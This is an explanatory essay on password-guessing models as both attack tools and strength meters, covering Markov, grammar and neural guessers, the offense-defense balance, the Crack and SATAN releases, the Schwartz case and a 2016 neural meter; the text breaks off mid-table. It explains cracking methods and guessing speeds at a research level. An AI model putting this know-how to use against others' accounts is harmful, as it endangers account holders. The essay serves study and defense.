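# Offense-defense balance when one generative model both guesses and audits passwords

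## How one model can guess a password and grade it

Most people choose their own passwords, and they choose in similar ways, such as capitalizing the first letter of a familiar word and adding a digit or two at the end. These habits are regular enough for a program to learn, so researchers train generative password models on leaked passwords. A trained model assigns a probability to any string of characters and can produce strings that people are likely to pick.

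An attacker can guess passwords using the strings that a generative password model produces. A website can use the model's probabilities to warn customers that a password is weak while they are choosing it. Software that does this is called a strength meter. Security researchers call a tool dual-use when its output serves an attacker and a defender equally well. Which side gains more from a password model depends partly on how sites store passwords and how many guesses an attacker gets.

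### Password hashes and the number of guesses

A competent site stores a hash of each customer's password instead of the password itself. The hash is a scrambled form of the password, computed with a one-way function, which is easy to run but impractical to reverse. At each login, the site hashes what the customer typed and compares the result with the stored hash.

*Password Cracking Using Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars* (Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2009) describes how an attacker with a copy of a password's hash can guess a password, hash the guess, and compare the two hashes. A match gives the attacker the password, or at least one that the site will accept. The attacker's success therefore depends on how many guesses they can make.

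Online guessing means trying passwords against a live login page, where the site can limit the number of attempts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes password rules for federal agencies, allows at most 100 consecutive failures on an account before the site must disable the password (*Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*). The count can restart once the owner logs in, so a patient attacker may get more than 100 tries over time. In *Fast, Lean, and Accurate*, Melicher, Ur and colleagues (2016) estimate that where attempt limits work, online guessing mainly threatens perhaps the million most predictable passwords. Without such limits, attackers can make guesses on a large scale against a live service. Melicher and colleagues cite the 2014 theft of celebrities' photos from Apple's iCloud as a probable example.

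Offline guessing means testing guesses against a stolen file of password hashes, where only computing power limits the attacker because no server counts failed attempts. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* puts the current rate at many billions of hashes per second and concludes that a password has to be orders of magnitude more complex to survive offline guessing than online guessing. The same holds for anything that a password encrypts directly, such as a disk or a password manager's vault.

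Sites have two standard ways to make a stolen file less useful. One is a salt, a random value that the site mixes into each password before hashing. Two customers with the same password then get different hashes, so an attacker cannot compute one table in advance and use it against everybody. The other is a deliberately slow hash function, which the site runs once per login but the attacker must run for every guess. If an attacker can test ten billion guesses a second, they reach the ten-billionth password on their list in one second. With a function that takes 10,000 times as long to compute, reaching the same password takes 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours.

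*Fast Dictionary Attacks on Passwords Using Time-Space Tradeoff* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2005) points out that slow hashing multiplies an attacker's work only by a constant factor, and that the slowest device a legitimate user might log in from limits that factor. A password a million times further down the list of guesses multiplies the work by a million, but the site can't achieve that by itself because the customer has to choose the password.

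### Three families of guesser

The oldest password guessers combine a word list with rules. Software such as John the Ripper or Hashcat takes each word in a dictionary and applies common alterations, such as adding a digit at the end. The number of guesses grows quickly. In an example from Weir and colleagues, adding every two-digit ending to a dictionary of 800,000 words yields 80 million guesses, and trying each word with and without a capital doubles that. A person has to decide which rules to try, and in what order.

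Statistical models learn the order from data. A Markov model, the simpler sort, predicts each character from the ones just before it. In the version that looks back one character, the probability of a string is

P(x₁x₂…xₙ) = ν(x₁) · ν(x₂|x₁) · … · ν(xₙ|xₙ₋₁)

where ν(x₁) is how often the first letter occurs and ν(x₂|x₁) is how often the second letter follows the first. For "cat" that means the frequency of c, times the chance that a follows c, times the chance that t follows a. Narayanan and Shmatikov took these frequencies from ordinary English and threw out every string below a threshold. Even a cruder model that ignored the order of letters let them discard about 85% of all eight-letter strings while keeping 90% of the plausible ones. They added a few patterns for capitals and digits and recovered 67.6% of 150 real passwords with a search space of two billion strings. The fastest earlier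 technique recovered 27.5%. The sample is small, and the authors conceded that simple tricks would have improved the older method's score, but the gap is wide enough that the main point stands: memorable passwords occupy a small corner of the possible ones.

Probabilistic grammars work with whole blocks of characters. Weir and colleagues split each password in a leaked set into runs of letters, digits and symbols, then counted how often each pattern of runs occurred and how often each digit or symbol filled its slot. When a run of digits was only one digit long, that digit was a 1 about half the time. Multiplying the frequencies gives a probability. In the paper's small worked example, the pattern of three letters, one digit and one symbol has probability 0.25, the digit 4 has 0.60 and the exclamation mark has 0.65, so three letters followed by "4!" have probability 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.0975.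 A dictionary fills in the letters, producing guesses such as "cat4!" and "hat4!". In one series of tests, the grammar cracked 28% to 129% more passwords than John the Ripper with the same number of guesses.

Neural networks are the third family. Like a Markov model, the network that Melicher and colleagues trained in 2016 gives a probability for the next character, but it uses far less memory and can produce sequences that never appeared in its training data.

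The statistical models had defensive uses early on. After finishing their work, Narayanan and Shmatikov learned that Jon Callas had written a program in 1991 that used the same Markov technique to generate passwords for people. Other researchers later proposed running Markov models on a site's servers as strength meters. In the conference talk *Modeling Password Creation Habits with Probabilistic Context Free Grammars*, Weir (2016) called cracking the most obvious use of grammars but also saw promise in them for writing better password policies and making honeywords. Honeywords are decoy passwords that a site stores beside the real one, so that a thief who tries a decoy reveals the theft.

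The 2009 paper also gives the standard defense of publishing such work. Administrators can estimate their risk by trying to crack their own users' passwords, but the estimate is only as good as the cracking method. Weir and colleagues argue that if the best attack is public, honest operators at least will not underestimate the danger. That holds only for operators who run the test, so it does not help the customers of those who never do.

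### The guess number

A password's guess number is how many guesses an attacker would need to reach it by trying the most likely passwords first. Suppose a site's customers use only three passwords, and a model has learned them perfectly.

| Password | Share of customers | Guess number | Accounts open after that many guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 80% |
| C | 0.2 | 3 | 100% |

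The attacker tries the passwords in order from the top of the list. One attempt per account opens half the accounts, two attempts open 80%, and the average account takes 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7 guesses. A strength meter uses the same list to look up a single password. When a new customer types A, the meter reports that it is first on the list, and a sensible site asks for a different password. Real models cover far too many strings to write out in order, so researchers usually estimate a password's place by sampling from the model.

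A guess number depends on the model that computes it. If the attacker's model is better than the meter's, the attacker will reach most passwords in fewer guesses than the meter predicts, and the customer will have been falsely assured.

It also goes out of date, because people respond to warnings. Suppose the meter persuades half of those who chose A to switch to C. The shares become 25% for A, 30% for B and 45% for C. An attacker with the old list now opens 25% of accounts on the first guess, down from 50%. But an attacker who trains a new model on a fresh leak will guess C first and open 45%, so most of the benefit is lost. With only three passwords available, the best result for the defenders is an even spread, which limits the first guess to a third of accounts. A meter therefore has to steer people towards different passwords, since just moving them off the worst choice achieves much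 less.

Rules about which characters a password must contain fail in much the same way. In NIST's example, a user who would have picked "password" will quite likely pick "Password1" if the site requires a capital and a number, and "Password1!" if it also requires a symbol. Attackers know these habits too. NIST now forbids such rules and requires sites to reject passwords on a blocklist of common or leaked ones. It advises against very long blocklists because they only need to cover the passwords an online attacker would try before reaching the attempt limit.

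Some attacks can succeed regardless of a password's guess number. In phishing, the attacker tricks someone into typing a password into a fake page. A keylogger is malicious software that records what a person types. Both work as well on a long random password as on "Password1!". Reusing a password also makes it less safe, since an attacker who obtains it from one badly run site can try it on others. Melicher and colleagues attribute the compromise of 20 million accounts on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, to reuse. A perfect meter on Taobao's registration page would not have helped customers whose good passwords had already leaked from another site.

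### What "offense-defense balance" means

The offense-defense balance compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to prevent it. The idea comes from the study of war. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) quote a typical illustration in which the balance is 3:1 if a state must invest $3 million to mount a successful attack on a state that has invested $1 million in its defense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the balance more loosely as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders.

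An attacker guessing passwords spends mostly computing time. The defender's burden is harder to add up, because the site pays for slower hashing and engineers, while its customers have to remember their passwords and put up with the irritation. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, counts the frustration of remembering thirty passwords as a real consequence of a balance that leans too far towards offense. Lohn lists several other things that "offense-defense balance" can refer to, including money, the extent of damage and the power to coerce, and doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, takes a compatible view based on costs, arguing that the balance makes sense only for specific operations with specific goals between specific adversaries. So it means little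 to say that password models favor attackers in general. One can say that they favor an attacker who holds a stolen file of fast, unsalted hashes, or that they do little for an attacker who faces a login page with a working attempt limit.

The balance can also shift as both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe modeled a contest in which attacker and defender both search the same software for unknown flaws. At low levels of investment, extra spending on both sides helps the attacker, who needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. At high levels it helps the defender, who starts to run out of flaws to fix. Passwords fit this model badly because the supply of weak ones isn't fixed. A site gains new ones whenever careless people register, so its engineers can't run out of them by searching.

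A more basic difficulty is that such models assume a defender who responds. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that many organizations do not. They cite UK government figures in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. They write that the literature on the offense-defense balance does not describe the risk to such organizations well. Slayton made a related point eight years earlier, that failures of cyber defense were largely failures of management.

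### Four questions for each case

If that is right, the offense-defense balance depends only partly on the quality of the tool. The rest depends on who had the tool first, who had to act on its output, how long that took, and what share of the defenders acted.

A head start helps only if it is long enough to use. Callas used a Markov model to generate passwords for people 14 years before Narayanan and Shmatikov published the attack, yet the attack still worked on two thirds of their sample. Publication gives everyone a method on the same day, and from then on the other three questions matter more.

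In an attack, the same person runs the model and uses its guesses, but some defenses depend on many people. Slow hashing protects every customer once a few engineers decide to use it, and customers don't have to do anything. A strength meter, once engineers install it, helps only the customers who read its warning, believe it and think of a better password. The two defenses could therefore perform very differently even if they were equally sound in principle.

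After a theft of hashes, customers can still save their accounts by changing their passwords, but only until the attacker guesses the old ones. The attacker will guess a password with a guess number of a few thousand almost at once. If a customer's guess number is very high, the attacker may never reach it, and the site can take a week to send the warning.

The share of defenders who act is often the hardest of the four to find out. The adoption gap is the difference between the number of defenders who could use a protective tool and the number who do. Suppose a free tool would cut the share of accounts that an attacker can open from 50% to 10%, and one site in five installs it. If all sites are the same size, the average falls only to 42%. The real effect could be smaller still, since attackers can focus on sites that haven't installed it.

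## Crack and SATAN: two audit tools given to everyone, 1991 to 1996

The argument over dual-use security tools is older than statistical password models. In 1991 a systems programmer at a Welsh university published a password guesser called Crack. In 1995 two security researchers published SATAN, a program that checks networks for known flaws. Both programs were free and meant for administrators who wanted to find weak spots in their own systems, but attackers could download them on the same day.

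### A password guesser written by an administrator

Alec Muffett was a programmer at the University College of Wales, Aberystwyth, whose computers ran the Unix operating system. Muffett (2004) recalls in *Crypticide I* that Crack began in the autumn of 1990, when he started tidying up an old password checker that was circulating among British computer scientists. He found the code ugly and rewrote it, and the new version was much better at guessing passwords. He suspects that he had accidentally fixed a bug.

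Crack, like John the Ripper, builds guesses from a word list and rules. It also builds them from each user's name, which Unix kept in the same file as the password hashes. On many Unix systems of the time, anyone with an account could read that file, so a student could run Crack as easily as an administrator.

Muffett posted Crack to Usenet, a network of public discussion groups. His retrospective gives the date as 15 June 1991, but the post itself, reprinted in *Exactly 21 years ago* (Muffett, 2012), is dated 15 July. He wrote in the post that Crack did nothing particularly clever and that he therefore had "no qualms" about releasing it.

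The bigger stir came on 23 August, when he posted version 3.2 with a much faster implementation of the Unix hash function. On a Sun 3/60, an unremarkable workstation, the standard implementation could check three passwords a second and the new one could check 35. Muffett worked out what that meant over a weekend:

- One machine: 35 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 2 = 6,048,000 checks
- The 20 or so machines in the student laboratory: 6,048,000 × 20 = 120,960,000 checks
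- Shared among 50 users: about 2.4 million guesses each

He had to divide the guesses among 50 users because Unix salted its hashes. At the old speed, the same laboratory would have managed only about 207,000 guesses per user. If Crack had tried passwords in the ideal order, everyone whose password had a guess number between 207,000 and 2.4 million would have become vulnerable to a weekend of guessing in August 1991, without having changed anything. The slow hash function had been protecting them, and it was slow partly because the code was inefficient.

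Faster hardware removed most of the rest. Muffett estimated that by 2004 a single PC could do the laboratory's weekend of work in 5 to 20 minutes. He ended the retrospective by saying that he wanted people to stop using the old hash function.

### Praise for administrators, expulsion for students

Muffett remembers some dissent about the release and much more support. He writes that administrators "were lauded for running it", while universities reprimanded or expelled students for doing the same. He found both reactions odd because Crack contained very little that was new until version 4.0, which came out that November. He was right that the methods were mostly old, but he had combined them in one fast, free package, and version 4.0 could also spread the work over a network of machines automatically.

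An administrator who ran Crack got a list of weak passwords and then had to persuade the users to change them, while an attacker with the same list could use it immediately. Muffett's manual, *Crack Version 4.1* (March 1992), describes an option to e-mail every user whose password the program has guessed. Muffett added it reluctantly, because so many administrators had already built their own. He worried that anyone who read a user's mail would learn that the account was easy to break into, and that the administrator would feel the job was done when the user might not log in for three months.

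The manual also tells administrators not to treat Crack as a substitute for a good password-changing program, one that refuses weak passwords. Muffett later wrote code for this purpose, *CrackLib*, which he documented in 1997. It checks a proposed password against a dictionary of up to 1.4 million words, undoing common alterations, and returns a reason if the password is bad. CrackLib was an early relative of the blocklist. It used an attacker's knowledge to stop people from choosing anything that Crack could guess, before there was a password to steal.

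CrackLib, however, does nothing until a programmer builds it into the software that users change their passwords with, and Muffett's instructions bluntly told people who couldn't do this not to waste their time with it. Anyone could run Crack the day they downloaded it, but once a programmer had built CrackLib in, it checked every later password change on that system. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, was still distributing an updated CrackLib in the 2010s.

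In 1997 the Boston hacker group L0pht released L0phtCrack, a Windows equivalent of Crack that both administrators and intruders could use.

### State v. Schwartz

The difference between the praised administrator and the expelled student was permission. An Oregon criminal case shows how a court handled it.

Randal Schwartz had looked after computers for Intel's Supercomputer Systems Division as a contractor. According to the appeal court's opinion in *State of Oregon v. Randal Lee Schwartz* (2001), he left the division in 1992 on poor terms but kept working for another part of Intel. The company disabled his passwords on all but one of the division's computers, which it missed by mistake. In the fall of 1993 he downloaded Crack and ran it on several Intel password files. Crack found the password of another user on the computer he could still reach. He logged in as that user, copied the division's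 whole password file, and recovered the passwords of more than 35 people, including the division's general manager.

Schwartz apparently hoped to win back respect by showing that security had declined since he left. He realized he had overstepped, told nobody, and went to California to teach a class. When he came back, he ran Crack again on a faster computer to get better figures for a report. On 28 October 1993 an Intel administrator noticed the program running, and the next day the company decided to call the police.

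A jury convicted Schwartz on three counts, none of them for possessing Crack. The first was for altering computers without authorization, by installing programs to get through Intel's firewall from outside, which he knew was against company policy. The other two were for using a computer for the purpose of theft, first of the password file and then of the individual passwords. Schwartz argued that he had taken nothing, since Intel still had the file and its employees could still log in. The appeal judges replied that "take" can include gaining control of something by copying it, and that the Oregon legislature had expressly included proprietary information among the things a person can steal.

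So the outcome depended on what Schwartz was allowed to do and what he took. If Intel had asked one of its administrators to audit the same file with the same program, it is hard to see what the crime would have been. This rule lets honest administrators use the tool, but it deters only people who think they might get caught. Intel caught Schwartz because he was running Crack on Intel's own computers. Intel would have noticed nothing if a thief had copied the file and guessed the passwords at home.

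Schwartz said he meant no harm, but his penalty was heavy. *Intel 'hacker' sentence expunged* (Espiner, 2007) lists five years of probation, 480 hours of community service, 90 days of deferred jail time and $68,000 in restitution, on top of legal bills that had passed $170,000 by the end of 1995. In 2001 the appeal court upheld the convictions but reversed the restitution order, because the trial judge had refused to hear evidence on whether Intel needed to hire outside lawyers. A court cleared his record in February 2007. Muffett was delighted, but wrote in *Randall Schwartz is Free* that 12 years is a punishment even if the record is cleared in the end.

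### A scanner for whole networks

Dan Farmer, who had written a popular package for checking a Unix machine from the inside, worked with Wietse Venema of Eindhoven University of Technology on a program to check machines from the outside, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN). The user names one or more computers. SATAN connects to each one, works out which services it offers, and compares the results with a list of about a dozen known problems. One of these problems was a directory service that let strangers download a file of password hashes, which they could then try to crack with a program like Crack.

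Farmer and Venema announced SATAN on 8 March 1995, four weeks before its release, in *What SATAN Is* (1995). They explained that it reports problems without exploiting them and includes a tutorial on how to fix each one. They admitted that it was "a two-edged sword" but argued that the problems were well known, that intruders had long exploited them, and that intruders already had more capable tools. Farmer and Venema also had such tools but chose not to publish them.

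The newspapers were not reassured. *Quotes about SATAN*, a page compiled by Farmer and Venema, has the *Oakland Tribune* comparing the release to mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 random addresses, and the *San Jose Mercury* comparing it to handing out rocket launchers at the local library. They presumably picked the most lurid examples, but the alarm was real. Brown (1995), in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*, reported that Silicon Graphics had fired Farmer over the plan, though Farmer described the parting as mutual. Brown also explained the serious objection, which was that SATAN gave anyone knowledge that had all been published but was so scattered that, in practice, only dedicated administrators knew where to find it.

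On 3 April, the CERT Coordination Center, a team at Carnegie Mellon University that helps sites deal with break-ins, issued an advisory titled *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995). Farmer and Venema had let CERT and several other response teams examine the program early, so the advisory could list each flaw along with advice on closing it. Administrators who read it promptly had two days to act before the program's release. In a later revision, CERT staff took a position between the two camps, writing that the flaws were not new but that an easy and widely available way to find them raised the threat to any site that had not fixed them.

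That judgment seems right, and it also explains why the tool did not help both sides equally. SATAN made it easier for administrators to find flaws and for intruders to find flawed machines. It did much less to reduce the administrator's remaining work of installing fixes or switching off services that people were using. *A Look at SATAN* (Fisher, 1995), written for the US Energy Department's incident team, noted that some of the flaws had no satisfactory solution yet. Fisher thought the safety of any system depended on who used SATAN on it first. But an administrator who ran it first and then put off the repairs would have gained nothing.

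### The days after the release

The predicted wave of attacks did not appear at once. On 7 April, Christopher Klaus observed in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* (Klaus, 1995), a mocking post to a security mailing list, that the Internet was still there. He argued that few intruders would bother with a program that needed 32 megabytes of memory and a web browser. Klaus was not neutral, since he had written a competing scanner and announced a new version of it in the same post.

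Leo Bicknell (1995) replied within hours, agreeing that the press had exaggerated but rejecting the reasoning. He pointed out that all the computer science undergraduates at his university had accounts on machines that could easily run SATAN, and that his staff probably wouldn't have noticed a small scan without a detection program. He also predicted that administrators would fix the flaws on almost every machine within a week.

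Defenders did respond quickly in some ways. Fisher's team had written Courtney, a free program that reports when someone is scanning a machine with SATAN. By 23 April, there was a second detector, called Gabriel, and a company was using the publicity to sell its own scanner (Gallivan, 1995, *InternetWorld Diary*).

CERT's *Vulnerability in SATAN* warned on 10 April 1995 that version 1.0 of the tool could expose the computer running it. CERT later corrected this first account as misleading, because the danger depended on how the user had set up the machine and the browser. Later versions of SATAN fixed the problem, but for a few days some careful administrators may have made themselves less safe by running the audit.

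### Farmer's survey

Bicknell's forecast got a rough test about 19 months later. In November and December 1996, Farmer scanned about 2,200 Internet computers without asking their owners (*Shall We Dust Moscow?*, Farmer 1996). He used SATAN at a modest setting, plus some extra tests based on public knowledge, and did not break into any of the computers. Around 1,700 of them hosted prominent websites, which he took from the categories of the Yahoo directory. For comparison, he drew 469 more or less at random from a list of Internet hosts.

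Farmer graded computers by the problems he found. A "red" computer had a known flaw that an intruder could exploit with a few simple commands or a published program. A "yellow" computer had a less serious flaw, or signs of a red-level flaw that he could have confirmed only by more intrusive testing. The table gives the results from his chapter *Conclusions and Recommendations*.

| Type of site | Computers scanned | Red or yellow | Red |
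| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banks | 660 | 68.3% | 35.6% |
| Credit unions | 274 | 51.1% | 20.4% |
| US federal sites | 47 | 61.7% | 38.3% |
| Newspapers | 312 | 69.6% | 38.8% |
| Sex sites | 451 | 66.1% | 25.5% |
| All prominent sites | 1,734 | 64.9% | 31.1% |
| Random computers | 469 | 33.1% | 17.3% |

Nearly two-thirds of the prominent sites had a potentially serious flaw, about twice the rate among the random computers. Farmer attributed this mainly to the prominent machines doing too much. The same computer might serve web pages, handle mail and distribute files, and each service added its own possible flaws. The sites intruders were most likely to target were therefore also easier to break into.

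The percentages are uncertain. Farmer called them upper limits because he had not confirmed that each flaw was real. Venema, who reviewed the data, told the journalist Simson Garfinkel, for *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack* (1996), that they were "probably on the conservative side" because SATAN recognizes only widely known problems. Both could be right, since the scan may have flagged some safe machines and missed some unsafe ones. Farmer also admitted to knowing little about statistics. He had added some tests to SATAN, so the results do not show exactly how many owners had ignored the flaws it checked for in April 1995. But even the red rate alone, 31%, is hard to reconcile with Bicknell's week.

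Some owners may not have cared much. Most of these websites were advertisements, often run by an outside company, and Farmer stressed that nobody could steal money by breaking into a bank's web page. The risk was mostly embarrassment, as when intruders covered the US Department of Justice's site with swastikas in August 1996.

Few people responded to the survey scans, although SATAN is not stealthy. One engineer quoted by its developers said that it shows up "like a rock concert" in the log of the machine it scans, and free detectors had been available since the month of its release. Farmer reports in *Testing methodology* that he received three e-mails about the survey, two from the owners of prominent sites and one from the random group. He saw signs of someone checking back on his computer only six more times. He could not tell how many others had noticed the scan and let it go, so the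 number of detections was presumably higher than the three complaints. One of the three people who wrote accepted an offer of a further scan, which found no problems.

Pethia, who managed the CERT Coordination Center, had given a US Senate subcommittee some of the reasons that summer. Administrators were often overworked, demand for skilled ones far exceeded supply, and organizations did not always install vendors' fixes, because installing them could be too long or complex a job for their staff.

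Farmer's own results may not have reached the people who could act on them either. He refused to name the sites, partly because their owners might not have known about the flaws, and he wondered in the report whether publishing the names would have done the public more good. He had scanned strangers' computers a year after the Schwartz verdict, and he told Garfinkel, "I sure as hell hope I don't get in legal trouble for this." Most of the specialists Garfinkel contacted thought Farmer was legally safe, because SATAN doesn't break into the computers it scans.

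### The missing count of attacks

Farmer measured how many machines were open to attack in late 1996. He had no matching figures from before April 1995, so his survey cannot show whether SATAN had made machines more or less secure. To find out, someone would have had to count the attacks made with SATAN and the attacks it prevented. Nobody did this for SATAN or for Crack.

The closest thing to a count is Howard's *Security Incidents on the Internet* (1998), which identified 4,299 genuine incidents in CERT's records for 1989 to 1995. About 10% of the records mention password cracking and 2.6% mention scanners. Those are probably underestimates, because CERT staff did not record methods systematically and only 18% of the records mention any tool. The figures cover all password crackers and scanners, so Crack's and SATAN's shares are unknown.

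Howard found that methods changed among the 25 most severe cases. Early intruders relied on simple commands and password cracking, but from 1993 intruders were using sniffers, programs that record passwords as they cross a network. A sniffer captures strong passwords as easily as weak ones, so running Crack regularly did not reduce that risk.

Reported incidents fell slightly between 1994 and 1995, after rising by at least 41% in each earlier year. The decline is weak evidence that SATAN did no harm, since, as Howard warns, the number of reports is a poor guide to the state of security. The number of incidents also depends on how one groups the reports. Pethia told the senators that CERT had handled over 2,400 incidents in 1995 alone, more than half of Howard's total for seven years.

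Most attacks were never reported. Howard cites two US military studies, one implying that victims reported about one attack in 140 and the other about one in eight. Estimates based on those studies put the number of Internet attacks in 1995 between 40,000 and 2.5 million. Even if SATAN had doubled or halved the number of attacks that year, estimates this rough could not show it.

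## The 2016 neural network that cracked passwords and ran as a strength meter

Melicher and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a neural network, tested it as both a password guesser and a strength meter, and published the two sets of results together. That is a better record than exists for Crack and SATAN, because nobody counted the attacks those tools helped or prevented. The paper won a best-paper award at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2016. The team also released the code, so sites and attackers got it at the same time.

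### Predicting one character at a time

The network takes the beginning of a password and outputs a probability for each possible next character, including a special symbol that marks the end. In the paper's worked example, the network is given "ba" and assigns the letter d a probability of 0.80. The network does not distinguish capital from lowercase letters, so a separate step splits the 0.80 into 0.72 for d and 0.08 for D, based on how often each form occurs in the training data.

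As with a Markov model, the probability of a whole password is the product of the predictions:

P(bad) = P(b) · P(a | b) · P(d | ba) · P(end | bad)

Suppose the network gives "b" a probability of 0.05 as the first letter, "a" 0.3 after "b", and the end symbol 0.1 after "bad". With the paper's 0.72 for "d", the probability of the password "bad" is 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.72 × 0.1 = 0.00108, or roughly one password in 900. The end symbol is needed because "bad" also begins "badger" and "badminton", and without it the model could not represent how many people stop after three letters.

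A Markov model predicts from a stored table, and the best Markov models look back about five characters. Melicher and colleagues let their network look back ten. The network stores a fixed number of numerical weights, which are adjusted during training until its predictions fit. The team's grammar needed 4.7 GB of disk space and their Markov model needed 1.1 GB, while the network needed 60 MB.

The researchers trained the network on leaked passwords, using one collection of 33 million and another of 105 million. Training took up to a week and a half.

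### Estimating a guess number by sampling

A password's guess number depends on how many passwords are more likely under the model, so the password's probability alone doesn't determine it. A password with a probability of about 1 in 33,000 could be the first guess of one model and the thousandth of another. For a good password, trillions of others may be more likely.

In 2015 Dell'Amico and Filippone, in *Monte Carlo Strength Evaluation*, published a way to estimate that number from a random sample. Draw n passwords from the model, so that each turns up about as often as its probability implies. Then go through the sample and, for every password likelier than the target, add 1/(n × its probability):

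passwords ahead of the target ≈ sum of 1 / (n · p(β)), over each sampled β with p(β) > p(target)

The guess number is this total plus one, for the target itself.

The method works because a password with probability p appears about n × p times in the sample. Each appearance adds 1/(n × p), so its appearances add up to 1 on average. Every password ahead of the target therefore counts once on average, even though most never appear, because each rare password that does appear adds enough to account for many that don't.

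The three-password site from the first section makes a convenient check, because C's guess number there is known to be 3. A typical sample of ten looks like this, with C as the target:

| Password | Probability | Times drawn | Each draw adds | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 5 | 1/(10 × 0.5) = 0.2 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 1/(10 × 0.3) = 0.333 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 2, so two passwords come before C and its guess number is 3, which is correct. If the sample instead has six draws of A, two of B and two of C, the total is 1.87 and the guess number is 2.87. Dell'Amico and Filippone proved that the estimate is right on average and that its error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. In this example, the standard deviation is 0.37 with ten draws and 0.037 with a thousand.

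For real models, they found that 100 to 1,000 samples give the right order of magnitude, which is enough for a strength meter, and that 100,000 reduce the error to about 1%. Melicher and colleagues used at least a million. Their margin of error was usually under 10%, and the exceptions tended to be passwords that would survive more than 10^18 guesses. In *Revisiting Monte Carlo Strength Evaluation*, Stanek (2024) improved precision slightly by replacing repeated probabilities in the sample with new ones, but confirmed that the estimate gets worse for very unlikely passwords. This is acceptable for a meter, since it hardly matters whether a password would last for 10^19 guesses or 10^20.

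The software samples only once, then keeps a sorted list of the sampled probabilities and their running totals. Stanek calculates that this list takes up 160 KB for 10,000 samples. To grade a new password, the software computes its probability and looks up the total. Dell'Amico and Filippone note that an earlier team ran a cluster of 64 computers for several days to simulate about 35 trillion guesses. Their own method took a fraction of a second, even for passwords that would survive about 10^24 guesses.

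### The guessing test

Melicher and colleagues compared the network with a grammar, a Markov model, John the Ripper and Hashcat on five collections of passwords. For four of them, researchers had paid people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to make up a password under a particular rule. The fifth was a sample of 30,000 passwords leaked from the hosting service 000webhost.

The network's lead was especially clear for passwords that had to have at least eight characters, including a capital, a lower-case letter, a digit and a symbol. It cracked 70% of 2,997 such passwords within 10^15 guesses, while the next best method cracked 57%. Sites had adopted rules like this to make passwords harder to guess, but part of the protection evidently came from the weakness of older guessing methods.

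The network matched or narrowly beat the best competing method up to around 10^10 guesses, then clearly outperformed it. This advantage therefore mattered mainly for offline guessing.

The network did worse than the other methods on the 000webhost passwords when trained on the larger collection, which suited that target badly. All the methods together beat the network alone because they failed on different passwords. The network was quicker to guess strings unlike anything in its training data but slower to guess some that resembled dictionary words. Auditors should use several methods, since a careful attacker would.

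### Sixteen days to list guesses, a fraction of a second to grade one

The 70% figure was estimated by sampling, without making 10^15 guesses with the network. It describes an attacker who could make that many guesses in the right order.

Sampling saves the defender from listing guesses, but an attacker needs the passwords themselves. Melicher and colleagues estimated that listing 10^10 guesses would take about 16 days on one Nvidia GTX 980 Ti, a powerful graphics card of the time. At that speed, about 7,200 guesses a second, 10^15 guesses would take about 4,400 years. Their meter graded a password in 124 milliseconds on a laptop, regardless of how many guesses cracking the password would take.

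Against fast hashes, the network generated guesses too slowly to keep an attacker's hardware busy. Someone able to test ten billion hashes a second would use up those 16 days of guesses in one second. The network could have kept up only if the hash function had been over a million times slower. Rule-based tools like Hashcat order their guesses less well but produce them quickly, and Melicher and colleagues give this speed as a reason for the tools' popularity. In 2016, the network was probably more useful for measuring passwords than for cracking them in bulk.

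Defenders could lose that advantage, because the team had not optimized the code and an attacker could divide the work among many machines. A hundred such cards would finish the first 10^10 guesses in under four hours, though 10^15 would still take them 44 years. The attacker also needs to make the list of guesses only once, since it can be reused on every stolen file, salted or not.

The 124 milliseconds, for their part, leave out the work of installing the meter and of thinking up a better password.

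### Fitting the network into a web page

A 60 MB file is too large to reasonably expect visitors to a registration page to download. Melicher and colleagues trained a second, smaller network of 2.7 MB, with 682,851 weights instead of 15.7 million. They rounded the weights, stored them as whole numbers and compressed the file to about 640 KB. A short list of common passwords that the network badly misjudged added up to 150 KB. According to Melicher, Ur and colleagues (2017), in *Better Passwords through Science (and Neural Networks)*, the finished version was 850 KB, less than half the size of an average web page.

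Shrinking the network reduced accuracy only slightly on eight-character passwords but more on those with at least 16 characters, which resemble English phrases and may need a larger model.

A ten-character password requires eleven runs of the network, one for each character and one for the end symbol. The meter saves the earlier results, so it has little left to compute when somebody types another character. An update took 17 milliseconds on average, well below the roughly 100 milliseconds at which people begin to notice a delay. The page also includes a precomputed table for turning probabilities into guess numbers.

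The meter runs entirely on the user's own device. Some passwords, such as one that unlocks an encrypted disk or a password manager, should never leave it. Even for an ordinary website, a meter that contacts a server at every keystroke can leak hints about the password through the timing and size of its messages.

### Erring on the low side

If a meter underestimates a password's strength, the customer wastes a little time thinking of a better one, but if it overestimates, the customer keeps a weak password and believes it is strong. Melicher and colleagues called overestimates unsafe errors and tuned the meter to avoid them by ignoring capitals and dividing every guess number by 300. The meter therefore rated a password that the network placed at three billion guesses as if it would take only ten million.

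They chose 300 so that the meter would underestimate about as often as zxcvbn, a free Dropbox meter that combines word lists with hand-written rules. They also compared their meter with the much simpler one that Yahoo used. To score all three, they sorted passwords into bands, each covering a factor of 10,000 in guess number, and checked whether each meter put a password in the right band. The right band came from the lowest guess number that any of the five full-sized guessing methods produced.

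| Meter | Eight characters: too high (unsafe) | Eight characters: too low | Strict rule: too high (unsafe) | Strict rule: too low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network | 164 | 1,147 | 115 | 1,711 |
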